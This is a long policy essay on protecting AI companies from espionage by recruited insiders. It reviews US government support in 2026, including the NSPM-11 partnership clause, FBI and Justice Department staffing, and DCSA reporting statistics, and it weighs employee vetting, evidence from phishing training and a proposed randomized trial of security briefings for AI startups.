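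SentinelOne recommends that AI companies aim for the controls used in the government's most secret programs, including strict compartments, travel reporting and reliability examinations, though it concedes that they may be unable to reach that level. Such controls may also be undesirable, because researchers solve problems partly by reading about other teams' failures, and a company that hides those failures from its own staff will repeat some of them. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Companies can reduce the conflict between security and speed by tightly restricting a few things, such as model weights and unreleased training methods, and leaving most other research open inside the company.

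Monitoring also changes how staff see their employer. The Task Force tells agencies to explain that their programs exist "to monitor and detect anomalous behavior, not to monitor people". That distinction won't do much to reassure an engineer whose own behavior is flagged. The company would probably reassure her more by publishing what it records, who can see the records and how long it keeps them.

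The hardest cases involve people who share information out of conscience, because in a log, sending documents to a safety group looks much the same as sending them to a competitor. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust", and the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports.

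Obama's order forbade the Task Force to try to deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Those laws don't cover everything an AI researcher might want to reveal, and a company is entitled to punish some leaks. But it can copy the federal rule by telling its insider-risk team in writing not to interfere with protected reports to regulators, and by giving someone outside the team the power to check that it complies. Without such a rule, a researcher worried about a dangerous model may assume that the former intelligence officers on the team are there to watch her, and so be slower to tell them about a stranger who offered her consulting work.

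## What the United States offers AI companies in 2026

An AI company can't see what the government knows about the people it hires, however closely it watches its own logs. In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump told several agencies to start helping with this. The memorandum is mainly about getting commercial AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster, but that one paragraph deals with protecting the companies that build it.

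### The June memorandum

Section 4(c) gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The officials are the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, help vetting staff, joint security research, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors.

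Because the wording is "may include", the four officials could meet the deadline by sharing reports about hackers, without vetting anyone. The help also depends on funding, and the memorandum gives companies no legally enforceable right to it.

Companies don't have to take part either, since the clause covers only "willing" ones. But the memorandum also directs agency heads to end contracts with companies whose "pattern of conduct" goes against administration policy, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) points out in a note to clients. Companies that sell to the government may therefore hesitate to reveal their security weaknesses to it.

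Anthropic has more reason than most to hesitate. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The secretary of war is one of the four officials meant to offer Anthropic help. The NSA, also represented among the four, has kept working with the company and is trying out its Mythos model, but also has its own interests. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models" and described many conversations with the leading developers about using and testing AI. He didn't mention protecting anyone's staff.

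### No task for the FBI

Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI's director, among others, but section 4(c) doesn't name him. Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum called on the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies, but in the memorandum that phrase describes partnerships for getting the newest models to national security staff quickly. Buying a good AI model would therefore be enough for an FBI office to carry out that part of the policy.

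The omission doesn't reduce the FBI's powers, so the bureau can still brief any company and investigate any theft of trade secrets. But the president gave the four named officials a deadline, and an FBI manager deciding whether to send an agent to an AI company or elsewhere has no such instruction to cite.

DiMolfetta reports that the White House used recent executive orders on quantum computing to direct the FBI and the intelligence agencies to better protect the country's quantum research from foreign spying. AI has no equivalent counterintelligence framework, only the general instruction to help safeguard it. Giving agencies a specific task for AI wouldn't guarantee better protection, but Congress would at least know whom to question if a laboratory lost its secrets.

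He made the comparison in his report on a House Intelligence Committee hearing of 21 July, where former officials asked for more intelligence resources to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". He argued that the government has to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said that years of counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking the spies and researchers whom China places in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, thought AI itself would change how services detect human spying.

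The witnesses had left the government, so they could criticize it freely but were less likely to know about current operations. They also did not have to explain where the extra agents would come from.

### What existed after the deadline

The four officials don't appear to have announced any partnership under section 4(c) by early December. They may have signed agreements quietly, since neither an intelligence agency nor an AI company gains much by publicizing which laboratory needs help.

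Section 4(c) names one existing office, the AI Security Center, as the NSA's channel to companies. The center has since changed its name because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* promises work with industry and universities, but gives the center's mission as secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. It defines the center's subject as protecting training data, models and their abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", and doesn't mention vetting. Most of this work wouldn't cover someone like Helen, the fictional engineer who sold a sham consultancy what she remembered of her team's failed experiments.

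Officials have done more about distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. In April, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the administration planned to tell AI companies about the tactics used in large Chinese distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA have also accused Chinese firms, in a joint advisory, of extracting restricted capabilities from American models, according to Lyngaas' *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In October, the NSA and other agencies published advice on handling AI security incidents (NSA, 2026).

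Officials can warn companies about distillation more easily than about recruitment. They can describe a suspicious pattern of queries in an advisory without accusing any employee, and a company can block the accounts involved the same day. Every company can use the same advisory, whereas a report that a foreign officer is trying to recruit a particular engineer helps only one company and may expose a source.

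### The task forces of late 2026

The White House announced several new arrangements that autumn, but they seem to address espionage against AI companies little, if at all. On 29 September it presented an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord is voluntary and would in effect let companies police their own development of AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

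On 4 October, the day after the deadline in section 4(c), Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Cybersecurity Dive's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) noted the absence of CISA, which has long experience advising private companies on security.

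The Force could still be useful against espionage. Clayton is one of the four officials named in section 4(c). A company that receives separate calls from the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the FBI would benefit if someone decided which agency should handle a suspected spy. The memorandum calls for agencies to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable". Clayton praised the Force when he spoke of foreign threats after the arrest of OpenAI's engineer, but OpenAI and the FBI had already handled the case he was describing.

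On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. According to IANS, it is meant to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. Theft and misuse overlap, because a foreign service that steals a model may go on to misuse it. But prosecutors can spend all their time on people who use AI to commit fraud or hack hospitals without visiting the company that made the model.

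### What vetting help could mean

The memorandum doesn't define "personnel vetting", which could mean anything from a leaflet about checking references to a full background investigation. It also doesn't specify which records agencies may search, whose consent they need or what they may tell the company. Existing law and older programs give some idea of the options.

| Kind of check | Records | Consent | What the company learns |
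|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial background check | Courts, schools, past employers, sometimes credit | Applicant's written permission | The contents of the report |
| Government name check | Agencies' own files | Written consent or a legal exception | Whatever the agency agrees to tell it, possibly nothing |
| Clearance investigation | Government and private records, interviews, a long questionnaire | Signed releases | Whether the person has a clearance |

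Clearances won't cover most AI staff, who don't need classified information for their work. A name check is more realistic. The company would send a name, date of birth and passport number, and an agency would compare them with visa and travel records, watchlists, past investigations and intelligence reports. A commercial screening firm can confirm that an applicant has the degree he claims, but it can't know that an intelligence officer paid for his last trip abroad.

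Some checks would need more than a memorandum. The FBI can't simply run any private employer's applicants through its fingerprint files. Congress has authorized such checks for banks and nuclear power plants, among others, and AI companies would probably need a similar law.

Under the Privacy Act, which also limited what the FBI could tell Twitter, an agency can disclose its records about a citizen or permanent resident with that person's written consent. An applicant who refuses to sign won't get the job, so the consent isn't entirely free, but the same is true of commercial background checks. Engineers on work visas are a harder case because the Act generally doesn't protect them, so an agency could tell the company more about them than about citizens. The company can avoid this difference by asking everyone in a given role to sign the same form and asking the agency to apply the same limits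 to all of them.

The federal government has previously screened private-sector workers while telling their employers almost nothing. Until 2023, high-risk chemical plants sent workers' names to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with the terrorist watchlist and generally didn't tell the plant about a match. This protected investigations and spared workers from being fired over a mistaken match. The same approach would frustrate an AI company, which wants to know about a concern before it gives someone access to its training code.

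If a name check returned only a "yes" or "no", a company that got a "no" would be in much the same position as one that receives a vague warning about a spy. It couldn't ask the applicant about a concern it didn't know. It might also face a discrimination claim if most of the people it rejected came from one country, because a voluntary partnership probably wouldn't qualify for the national security exception in employment law. Some refusals would be errors, because many Chinese surnames are very common and different people's names often become identical in the Latin alphabet. People who are refused a clearance can usually learn the reasons and appeal, but an applicant who failed a name check could do neither unless the partnership allowed it.

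The agency would do better to withhold a match until an investigator has confirmed that it has the right person. The FBI could then give the company a defensive briefing that describes the behavior to look for, and the company could use the briefing to decide about access. This would take longer than giving the company a yes or no, and it would need the FBI, which section 4(c) leaves out.

Agencies should also collect as little information about AI researchers as possible. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers, whom US officials linked to China, had stolen background investigation records on more than 21 million people. A similar file listing AI researchers' debts and relatives abroad would save a foreign recruiter months of work.

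Even a good check at hiring has limited value. Saudi officials cultivated Twitter's employees, and a Chinese university invited GE's engineer, after the companies had hired them. Repeated checks would be more likely to find such contacts, but staff would have to accept government checks throughout their employment. Vetting would be most useful against applicants with stolen identities, such as the false applicants Anthropic reported. The government holds the real person's passport photograph, so an official could spot a stranger using that person's name without looking into anyone's politics or family.

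### Fewer people to do the work

Agencies can't offer much of this support without staff. A letter from the Office of Rep. Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, cites an October 2025 Washington Post finding that nearly a quarter of the FBI's roughly 13,000 agents (more than 3,000) were assigned to immigration enforcement, and up to 40 percent in the largest field offices. The Intercept (2026) quotes a critic of the reassignments who says 6,500 FBI personnel were working on immigration in September 2025. His figure includes anyone who spent at least an hour a day on it, so it could represent as few as 800 full-time jobs. The Post's figure better indicates how many agents were taken off other work, but it doesn't show how many of them had been working on counterintelligence.

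Other changes affected counterintelligence more directly. CNN reports that the FBI fired a dozen people from CI-12, a counterintelligence unit, and forced out senior officials who had overseen counterintelligence. Marcus writes in The Independent that the bureau also planned to move about 1,500 agents out of Washington. In the same article, former senior agents warn that the changes leave the FBI poorly equipped against espionage. The move could put more agents near AI companies. But when the FBI sent headquarters supervisors to work on street investigations in the 1990s, spy cases that crossed several field offices suffered. The same difficulty would arise if a foreign intelligence service courted engineers in San Francisco, Seattle and New York.

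The White House has also proposed cutting the FBI's budget by more than $500 million, according to The Bulwark. The bureau hasn't accepted that its priorities leave the country exposed. After shifting agents toward counterterrorism, it said it continuously realigns its resources "to respond to the most pressing threats", according to Tickle the Wire's *FBI Shifts Focus Back to Counterterrorism Amid Iran Threats*. Its statement doesn't include the number of agents still working on espionage against companies.

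The Justice Department's National Security Division, whose head must approve economic espionage charges, has shrunk too. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Admits ‘Unprecedented’ National Security Staffing Challenges* reports funding for 321 positions, compared with an authorized 434 two years earlier. CNN's sources say many of the division's offices have lost at least half their employees. Both accounts can be true, since a funded position may be empty and some offices lost more people than others.

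The US counterintelligence center writes much of the public guidance for companies and combines reports from different agencies to detect new espionage campaigns, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers. If an AI company in Boston and another in San Diego each report a strange consulting offer, combining the reports could show that both offers came from the same people. According to Government Executive (2025), the center had already gone from five directors to one by September 2025, and officials expected severe budget cuts.

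The FBI has still acted on urgent cases. Agents arrested OpenAI's engineer nine days after staff found the recorder, and three days before his flight. Craig Missakian, the US attorney for the Bay Area, said in May that "there is no more important national security issue" than foreign theft of technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). His office can bring ordinary trade secret charges without the National Security Division's approval. A shortage of agents would probably first affect routine visits, such as talks to a company's new engineers, because an office can postpone them but not an arrest at an airport.

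### The strike force

The Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to make these agencies work together to stop hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. According to the Commerce Department, it brought together the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions. It had charged 25 cases by the end of 2024, IANS reports, citing The New York Times. That is fewer than two per office in about two years. Such cases take a long time to build, so the number isn't necessarily low, but at that rate the strike force could not have protected many individual companies.

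Six people told the Times that the Trump administration later disbanded the strike force. In a client alert written after the Google engineer's conviction in January 2026, Steptoe had still treated it as part of the government's enforcement effort. If the Times's sources are right, the administration ended it so quietly that specialist lawyers didn't notice. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. In the reply as IANS quotes it, the official didn't deny that the strike force was gone.

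The agents and prosecutors still have their powers, and most presumably still have their jobs, but they have lost regular contact with each other. In the Nvidia affair, the company's general counsel took his questions about Alice Huang to the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff may not have known that intelligence officials suspected her of spying. Investigators from Commerce and the FBI who already worked on cases together would have had a better chance of connecting his call with the suspicion, though they might still have decided to tell Nvidia nothing.

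### Help for startups

Section 4(c) is about the country's "most cutting-edge" AI, so it probably applies to a handful of large laboratories. The memorandum mentions companies "large and small", but that passage is about whose technology the government should buy.

The NSA took a similar approach before the memorandum. In September 2024 the head of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that the center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years. For AI, she said, it wanted fewer partnerships, with "big frontier companies", which she called "quality over quantity". This approach makes sense for an agency with few specialists, since a large laboratory's models may be worth more to a foreign state than those of 100 startups combined. But it also gives that state a reason to target startups, particularly those whose founders recently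 left a large laboratory and know how it trains its models.

Suppose Ruth's 12-person company, which trains models to predict faults in power grids, were in Oakland instead of Leeds. She would have no American equivalent of the security review that the British government subsidizes for small firms. If she sold software to a naval base, she could use the free network protection that the NSA offers defense contractors, including small ones. That would help against hackers, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to trust a visiting researcher. Her state government probably couldn't help with that either. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the July hearing that many states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying.

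A small AI startup in the San Francisco area can call the FBI's office there without meeting any test of size or importance. If it reports a theft in progress, agents have good reason to come quickly. If it only wants someone to talk to its staff about fake recruiters, it competes with much larger companies for an agent's time, and the FBI has no obligation to send anyone. The startup also can't easily find out how similar companies usually fare with such requests. In the 1990s the government reported how many companies the FBI had briefed, but the bureau doesn't seem to publish a comparable figure for AI startups.

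## Measuring whether outreach works

Even if the FBI published how many AI startups it briefs each year, Congress couldn't tell from that number whether the briefings had protected anything. An outreach program can count its activities, such as talks, and the firms and staff it reaches. With more effort, it can count changes in behavior, such as an engineer reporting a strange consulting offer or a company starting to check the uploads of people who resign. The goal is to reduce successful thefts, but that reduction is much harder to measure.

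Agencies tend to publish measures of their activity rather than its effects. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, reports that people completed 5.4 million DCSA security courses in a year, but one person can complete several courses, so the figure doesn't show how many people took them. The FBI's old figure of almost 20,000 companies briefed in two years measures reach. *Industrial Security* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit of DCSA, comes closer to measuring behavior. It reports that in fiscal 2025 DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews of cleared companies and recorded over 800 violations and over 1,000 unresolved weaknesses. But an agency that sends out more inspectors will find more violations, even if companies are becoming more careful.

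A theft that a briefing prevents leaves no record. An engineer who ignores a recruiter may have remembered the FBI's advice or may simply have been busy. Successful thefts can also stay hidden, as Linwei Ding's did at Google for more than 18 months. Prosecutions are a poor measure of outreach because cases like the 25 that the Disruptive Technology Strike Force charged mostly begin after prevention has failed.

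Thefts by recruited insiders are also so rare that most statistical tests would struggle to show whether outreach reduces them. Suppose 1 percent of AI startups lose secrets this way each year, and briefings cut that to half a percent. Even if every theft came to light, a researcher would need about 4,700 briefed startups and as many unbriefed ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and there may not be that many suitable firms.

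### Fewer reports but more incidents

The usual measure of whether outreach changes behavior is the number of suspicious contacts that companies report. A rise can mean that spies are making more approaches or that staff are better at noticing them. The figures in DCSA's 2026 report, which covers fiscal 2025, are even harder to interpret. According to IANS, the agency identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology, up from more than 2,700 the year before, while suspicious contact reports fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000.

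Companies send reports to DCSA, which reviews them to find incidents that probably involved a foreign entity, according to an HSToday article on the fiscal 2021 figures. DCSA found about one incident for every 12 reports in fiscal 2024 and about one for every eight in fiscal 2025. These ratios are rough because several employees may report the same approach.

Incidents rose by only about 7 percent, and officials' counts of serious reports differ by more than that. DCSA's director, David Cattler, said in August 2025 that 3,000 to 4,000 of the previous year's 32,000 reports were serious, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). Another DCSA official, quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, spoke of 4,000 or 5,000 credible reports out of about 30,000 a year. Neither figure matches the published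 2,700, though the officials may have been using different definitions.

Older figures are no easier to compare:

| Fiscal year | Suspicious contact reports | Incidents identified |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6,026, counted after screening | Not given separately |
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" |
| 2022 | More than 26,000 | Not given |
| 2024 | About 32,000 | More than 2,700 |
| 2025 | More than 22,000 | About 2,900 |

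The apparent quadrupling of reports between 2018 and 2021 may be due to a change in what was counted. The 2018 edition of DCSA's *Targeting U.S. Technologies* counted a contact only if DCSA saw at least an even chance that someone had tried to get protected information or compromise a cleared employee, while the later totals seem to include everything that companies sent in. The number of facilities can't explain the increase, since it fell from about 13,000 to an estimated 12,550, according to the edition for fiscal 2021. The 2018 figure may be closer to today's count of incidents. Comparing those two would suggest that serious approaches have halved since 2018, but the definition more probably changed again, since the agency warns that the threat is growing.

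### Which explanations fit

A general drop in staff's willingness to report would not by itself explain the fiscal 2025 figures. Reports fell by about 31 percent, and if that were the only change, incidents should have fallen by about as much, to fewer than 1,900. DCSA found 2,900, so foreign approaches would also have had to rise by more than half in a single year. This is possible, but it requires two large changes in opposite directions. A drop in spying fits the figures even less well, unless analysts became much better at recognizing it.

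A simpler explanation is that most of the missing 10,000 reports were weak ones. Company security officers may have learned to leave out ordinary spam. Firms may also have received fewer unsolicited résumés, which made up 28 percent of reported collection attempts in the previous report, according to DCSA (2026). One applicant can send the same résumé to hundreds of firms, so a few senders could change the total substantially. The September 2026 announcement of the new report, carried by Targeted News Service, lists approaches to experts first and employment-related approaches second. This order is only weak evidence that résumés declined, because a press officer may have wanted a fresh headline.

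The change could also have happened inside DCSA. Analysts had almost a third fewer reports to read, so they may have spent longer on each one and recognized incidents they would have missed before. They may also have changed how they merge duplicates.

The agency's new awareness campaign can't be responsible, because it began in January 2026, almost four months after fiscal 2025 ended. It will make next year's figures harder to interpret, since it urges staff to file more reports. If the total rises, DCSA will have to work out whether the campaign produced useful reports, produced more spam, or had no effect.

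DCSA could settle much of this with data it probably already holds. If many facilities that used to report sent in nothing in fiscal 2025, willingness to report has probably fallen. If the same facilities are reporting but DCSA rejects fewer of their reports, the quality has improved. Analysts could also grade a mixed sample of reports from both years, without knowing which year each came from, to reveal any change in their standards. But the agency's computer system may be an obstacle. HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of the 2026 audit, says the current system lacks the analytic tools to identify risks and regional trends easily.

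The best check would compare DCSA's files with what the FBI learns independently. Suppose the FBI discovers 50 approaches to cleared staff in a year through informants, searches and intelligence, and companies had reported 20 of them, which suggests a reporting rate of about 40 percent. If the rate was 60 percent a year earlier, staff are reporting a smaller share of approaches, even if the total number of reports has risen. The 50 cases wouldn't be a random sample, because the FBI watches some foreign services more closely than others, but the comparison between years would still be useful if the FBI's methods hadn't changed much. The two agencies could publish the percentages without describing any case.

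None of this would cover AI companies without classified work. They don't have to file such reports, so nobody has even a flawed total for them.

### Three true reports among 103

More reports can also do harm, especially when they concern colleagues rather than strangers, because most will be false alarms, as with monitoring software. In a hypothetical AI company with 5,000 employees, a foreign service has recruited five. After a briefing, colleagues report three of the five recruits (60 percent) and mistakenly report about 100 of the other 4,995 employees (2 percent). The company now has about 103 names, of which only 3 percent are recruits, and two recruits remain unreported.

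If each case takes an investigator two days, the list will take her most of a working year. She needs a quick first check to rule people out, such as seeing whether the person has opened files unrelated to his job. She also can't assume that people are safe because nobody has reported them, since two of the five spies are in that group.

A company that suspended everyone a colleague reported would suspend about 33 innocent people for each spy. The mistakes probably wouldn't be spread evenly across the staff. Suppose a quarter of the staff were born in China, and colleagues mistakenly report 5 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. The average is still 2 percent, but the Chinese-born quarter receives more than 60 of the 100 mistaken reports. The China Initiative's failed cases against academics have already given such employees reason to worry about false accusations.

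A better briefing might therefore produce fewer reports. If a briefing persuades staff to report 80 percent of the recruited employees but doubles the number of mistaken reports, the company gets about 204 reports, of which four are correct. If it leaves the rate at 60 percent and halves the number of mistaken reports, the company gets about 53, of which three are correct. An agency that judges its briefings by the number of reports would prefer the first. Some companies might too, because it catches one more spy, but it would also put about 150 more innocent people under suspicion.

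DCSA's ratio of one incident in eight reports isn't comparable to the 3 percent figure, because most suspicious contact reports concern an outsider's approach, and an incident doesn't mean that anyone agreed to spy. Briefers can freely encourage staff to report messages they receive themselves, since these reports put no colleague under suspicion. They should be more careful about asking staff to watch one another.

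The government continuously checks people with security clearances, and the checks produce alerts about individuals. Defense contractors complained and asked for better figures on these alerts, and DCSA is now collecting more information on how it handles and resolves them, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). A company that asks its staff to report colleagues should keep similar records, including how many reports led to no finding and how long each person was under suspicion.

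### Evidence from phishing training

There seems to be no published randomized trial of counterintelligence briefings. The closest good evidence comes from training against phishing, the use of fraudulent e-mails to trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. Employers can send harmless imitations to thousands of staff and record who falls for them.

Grant Ho and colleagues published one of the largest such experiments in 2025. Over eight months, they sent ten imitation phishing e-mails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, and randomly assigned them to several kinds of training or to none. Staff in the training groups received the training immediately after clicking a bad link. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Staff who had recently taken the annual security course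 did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The content of a phishing test e-mail affected whether people clicked far more than training did. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked a link to update an e-mail password, but about 31 percent clicked one about the vacation policy. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests, though they chose to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

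Andrew Rozema and James Davis reported a similar result the same year from a study of more than 12,500 employees at a US financial technology company. Training had no significant effect on whether employees clicked on phishing e-mails or reported them. The click rate again depended on the e-mail, ranging from about 7 percent for the easiest to recognize to 15 percent for the hardest.

An earlier study by Daniele Lain and colleagues, published in 2022, had more encouraging results on reporting. It followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training pages shown after a bad click didn't help, and seemed to make people more likely to click again. But staff who had a button for reporting suspicious e-mails kept using it throughout the study, and the first reports of a new e-mail arrived within minutes, so the company could protect everyone else who had received it.

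The effects of training may also wear off. In a 2020 study, Benjamin Reinheimer and colleagues tested about 400 German public employees and found that the employees were still better at recognizing phishing four months after a course, but not after six.

These phishing results apply only partly to human recruitment. Someone who clicks a link makes the mistake in a second, while an engineer who writes papers for a sham consultancy has weeks to become suspicious, so a briefing has more chances to help her. But she is also being paid, she may like the man who pays her, and reporting him would mean admitting what she has already sold. Phishing tests don't reproduce these pressures. The quality of the bait probably matters in both cases, since a paid question about an engineer's own specialty is likely to work better than a vague offer from a stranger. Staff who have only seen clumsy examples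 in a briefing may not recognize a convincing one.

The finding about fast reports is the most useful for AI companies. A fake consultancy that advertises for analysts will hear from people at several firms, so an early report from one could protect the others if someone passes on the warning.

### Why people don't report colleagues

The research on reporting colleagues is older and rests mostly on interviews, so it gives people's reasons but no effect sizes. In a 2003 study for PERSEREC, the Defense Department research center that reviewed the 1990s briefings, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies asked federal supervisors and staff why they reported so little. People said they would report conduct obviously connected to espionage. They were much less willing to report a colleague's drinking, debts or marriage problems, because they couldn't see what these had to do with security and didn't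 want to damage the colleague's career.

Mary Rowe, a longtime ombudsperson at MIT, and two colleagues gave similar reasons in a 2009 article on unacceptable behavior at work in general. People fear losing friends or suffering retaliation, doubt that they have enough proof, and expect that nothing useful will happen.

The PERSEREC findings apply fairly directly because they concern security, but the people in that study worked for the government and were required to report some things. AI engineers without clearances have no such duty and would probably report even less. A briefing for them should name a few specific acts, such as asking a colleague to scan one's badge, as Ding did. A long list of personal troubles would produce few useful reports and many mistaken ones like those in the invented example.

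### What the Senate review found

The government has done little to find out whether its outreach works. The fullest review is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Organizational Assessment* (2022) of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which followed two years of research by nonpartisan committee staff, according to the committee's announcement.

The reviewers found that the national counterintelligence strategy, which the center writes, contained no performance measures and didn't specify what the work would cost or who would do it. The center's acting director, Mike Orlando, answered that the center lacked the authority to set such measures. His predecessor, William Evanina, said the center simply "trusts" agencies to follow the strategy.

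A 2002 law requires the center to evaluate how well the strategy is working. The center reviews the intelligence agencies with a yearly 59-question survey followed by visits, but it can't make private companies take part. The reviewers concluded that the center therefore couldn't fully evaluate how industry and universities protect the technology the strategy covers. One former official suggested that the center help companies assess their own security. Current officials thought the center couldn't evaluate whole industries, because it already struggled to get through the intelligence agencies.

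The same law requires surveys of how vulnerable the government and the private sector are to foreign intelligence. The center hadn't carried one out for about ten years. Without such a survey as a baseline, nobody can measure improvement.

The center regarded outreach as its most important area for growth but had no outreach plan. Many people told the reviewers that they had never heard of the center or couldn't remember seeing its materials. Most of the company and university officials interviewed said that government outreach was very limited and that the outreach they knew of came from the FBI. The reviewers spoke to too few companies and universities to represent American business, though officials at firms that agree to talk to Senate staff about spying are probably better informed than most.

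The reviewers did find measurable progress in one area, the federal insider threat programs. The center could check each agency against the minimum standards, and Congress provided more money. Many agencies outside the intelligence community improved considerably, at least in setting up their programs. Voluntary advice is harder to evaluate because it has no agreed minimum standards to check against.

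In *Statement for the Record*, Van Cleave (2022) went further than the reviewers. She was the first head of the national counterintelligence office, the center's predecessor, and told the committee that the office had failed to achieve the main goals for which Congress created it. A spokesperson for the center told CyberScoop that the center appreciated the committee's recommendations and would remain engaged "as appropriate".

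### A trial with AI startups

Outreach officials could learn a good deal from a fairly small experiment. Since they can't brief every startup at once, they could choose the order at random and compare briefed firms with those still waiting.

Suppose 120 AI startups with 10 to 100 staff volunteer. Researchers match them in pairs by size, location and whether anyone is in charge of security, then toss a coin for each pair to decide which firm gets the briefing now and which gets it six months later. If the FBI or MI5 learns of a specific threat to any of the firms, it warns that firm immediately, and the researchers leave the pair out of the comparison.

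Three months after the first briefings, the researchers send a test approach to five consenting employees at every firm. A made-up consultancy offers a fee for a short paper on the AI market, and anyone who replies gets a second and final message hinting at interest in unpublished work. The main result is the share of people who report the approach within a week. If 10 percent report it at the firms still waiting for a briefing and 20 percent at the briefed firms, 300 people in each group should be enough to detect the difference about four times in five, even if people at the same firm tend to respond somewhat alike.

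The researchers should also count both the genuine approaches and the innocent colleagues that staff report, because a briefing that doubles both may not be worth repeating. Visiting each firm could establish whether it has limited access to its training code or only written a policy about it. Testing the first sixty firms again nine months after their briefing would show whether the effect had faded.

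Consent makes the test fairer but less realistic. Staff would have to know that a fake approach might arrive during the year, so they would be more alert than usual. This affects both groups, so they can still be compared, but both would report more approaches than they would under ordinary conditions. Firms that volunteer probably also care more about security than other firms.

Some methods should be off limits even with consent. The researchers shouldn't use romance or threats, exploit visa worries or relatives abroad, or choose people by nationality. They must never accept confidential information, and should delete it unread if someone sends it. Employers should receive only totals, because an engineer who took a test as a favor and failed it could otherwise lose her next promotion. At a firm with 12 people even a total could identify someone, so the researchers should combine results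 from several firms.

The FBI could give the briefings, but a university should run the tests and keep the participants' names. Few engineers would volunteer if an FBI agent might learn that they had offered to write for a suspicious client. The researchers would also need permission from any networking site they used, because these sites generally forbid fake profiles.

The tests pose a risk to the firms because employees who expect them may dismiss a real recruiter as another experiment. The researchers should tell everyone to report every suspicious approach, and should confirm within a day whether it was a test. If it wasn't, the firm should call the FBI in the United States or the police in Britain.

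Britain's subsidized security reviews, which include follow-up visits after six months, already provide much of what is needed to measure whether outreach works. If more firms apply than there are places, the government could award the places by lottery instead of first come, first served, and ask the unsuccessful applicants the same questions six months later. This would cost little more than the present scheme and would not require anyone to pose as a spy.
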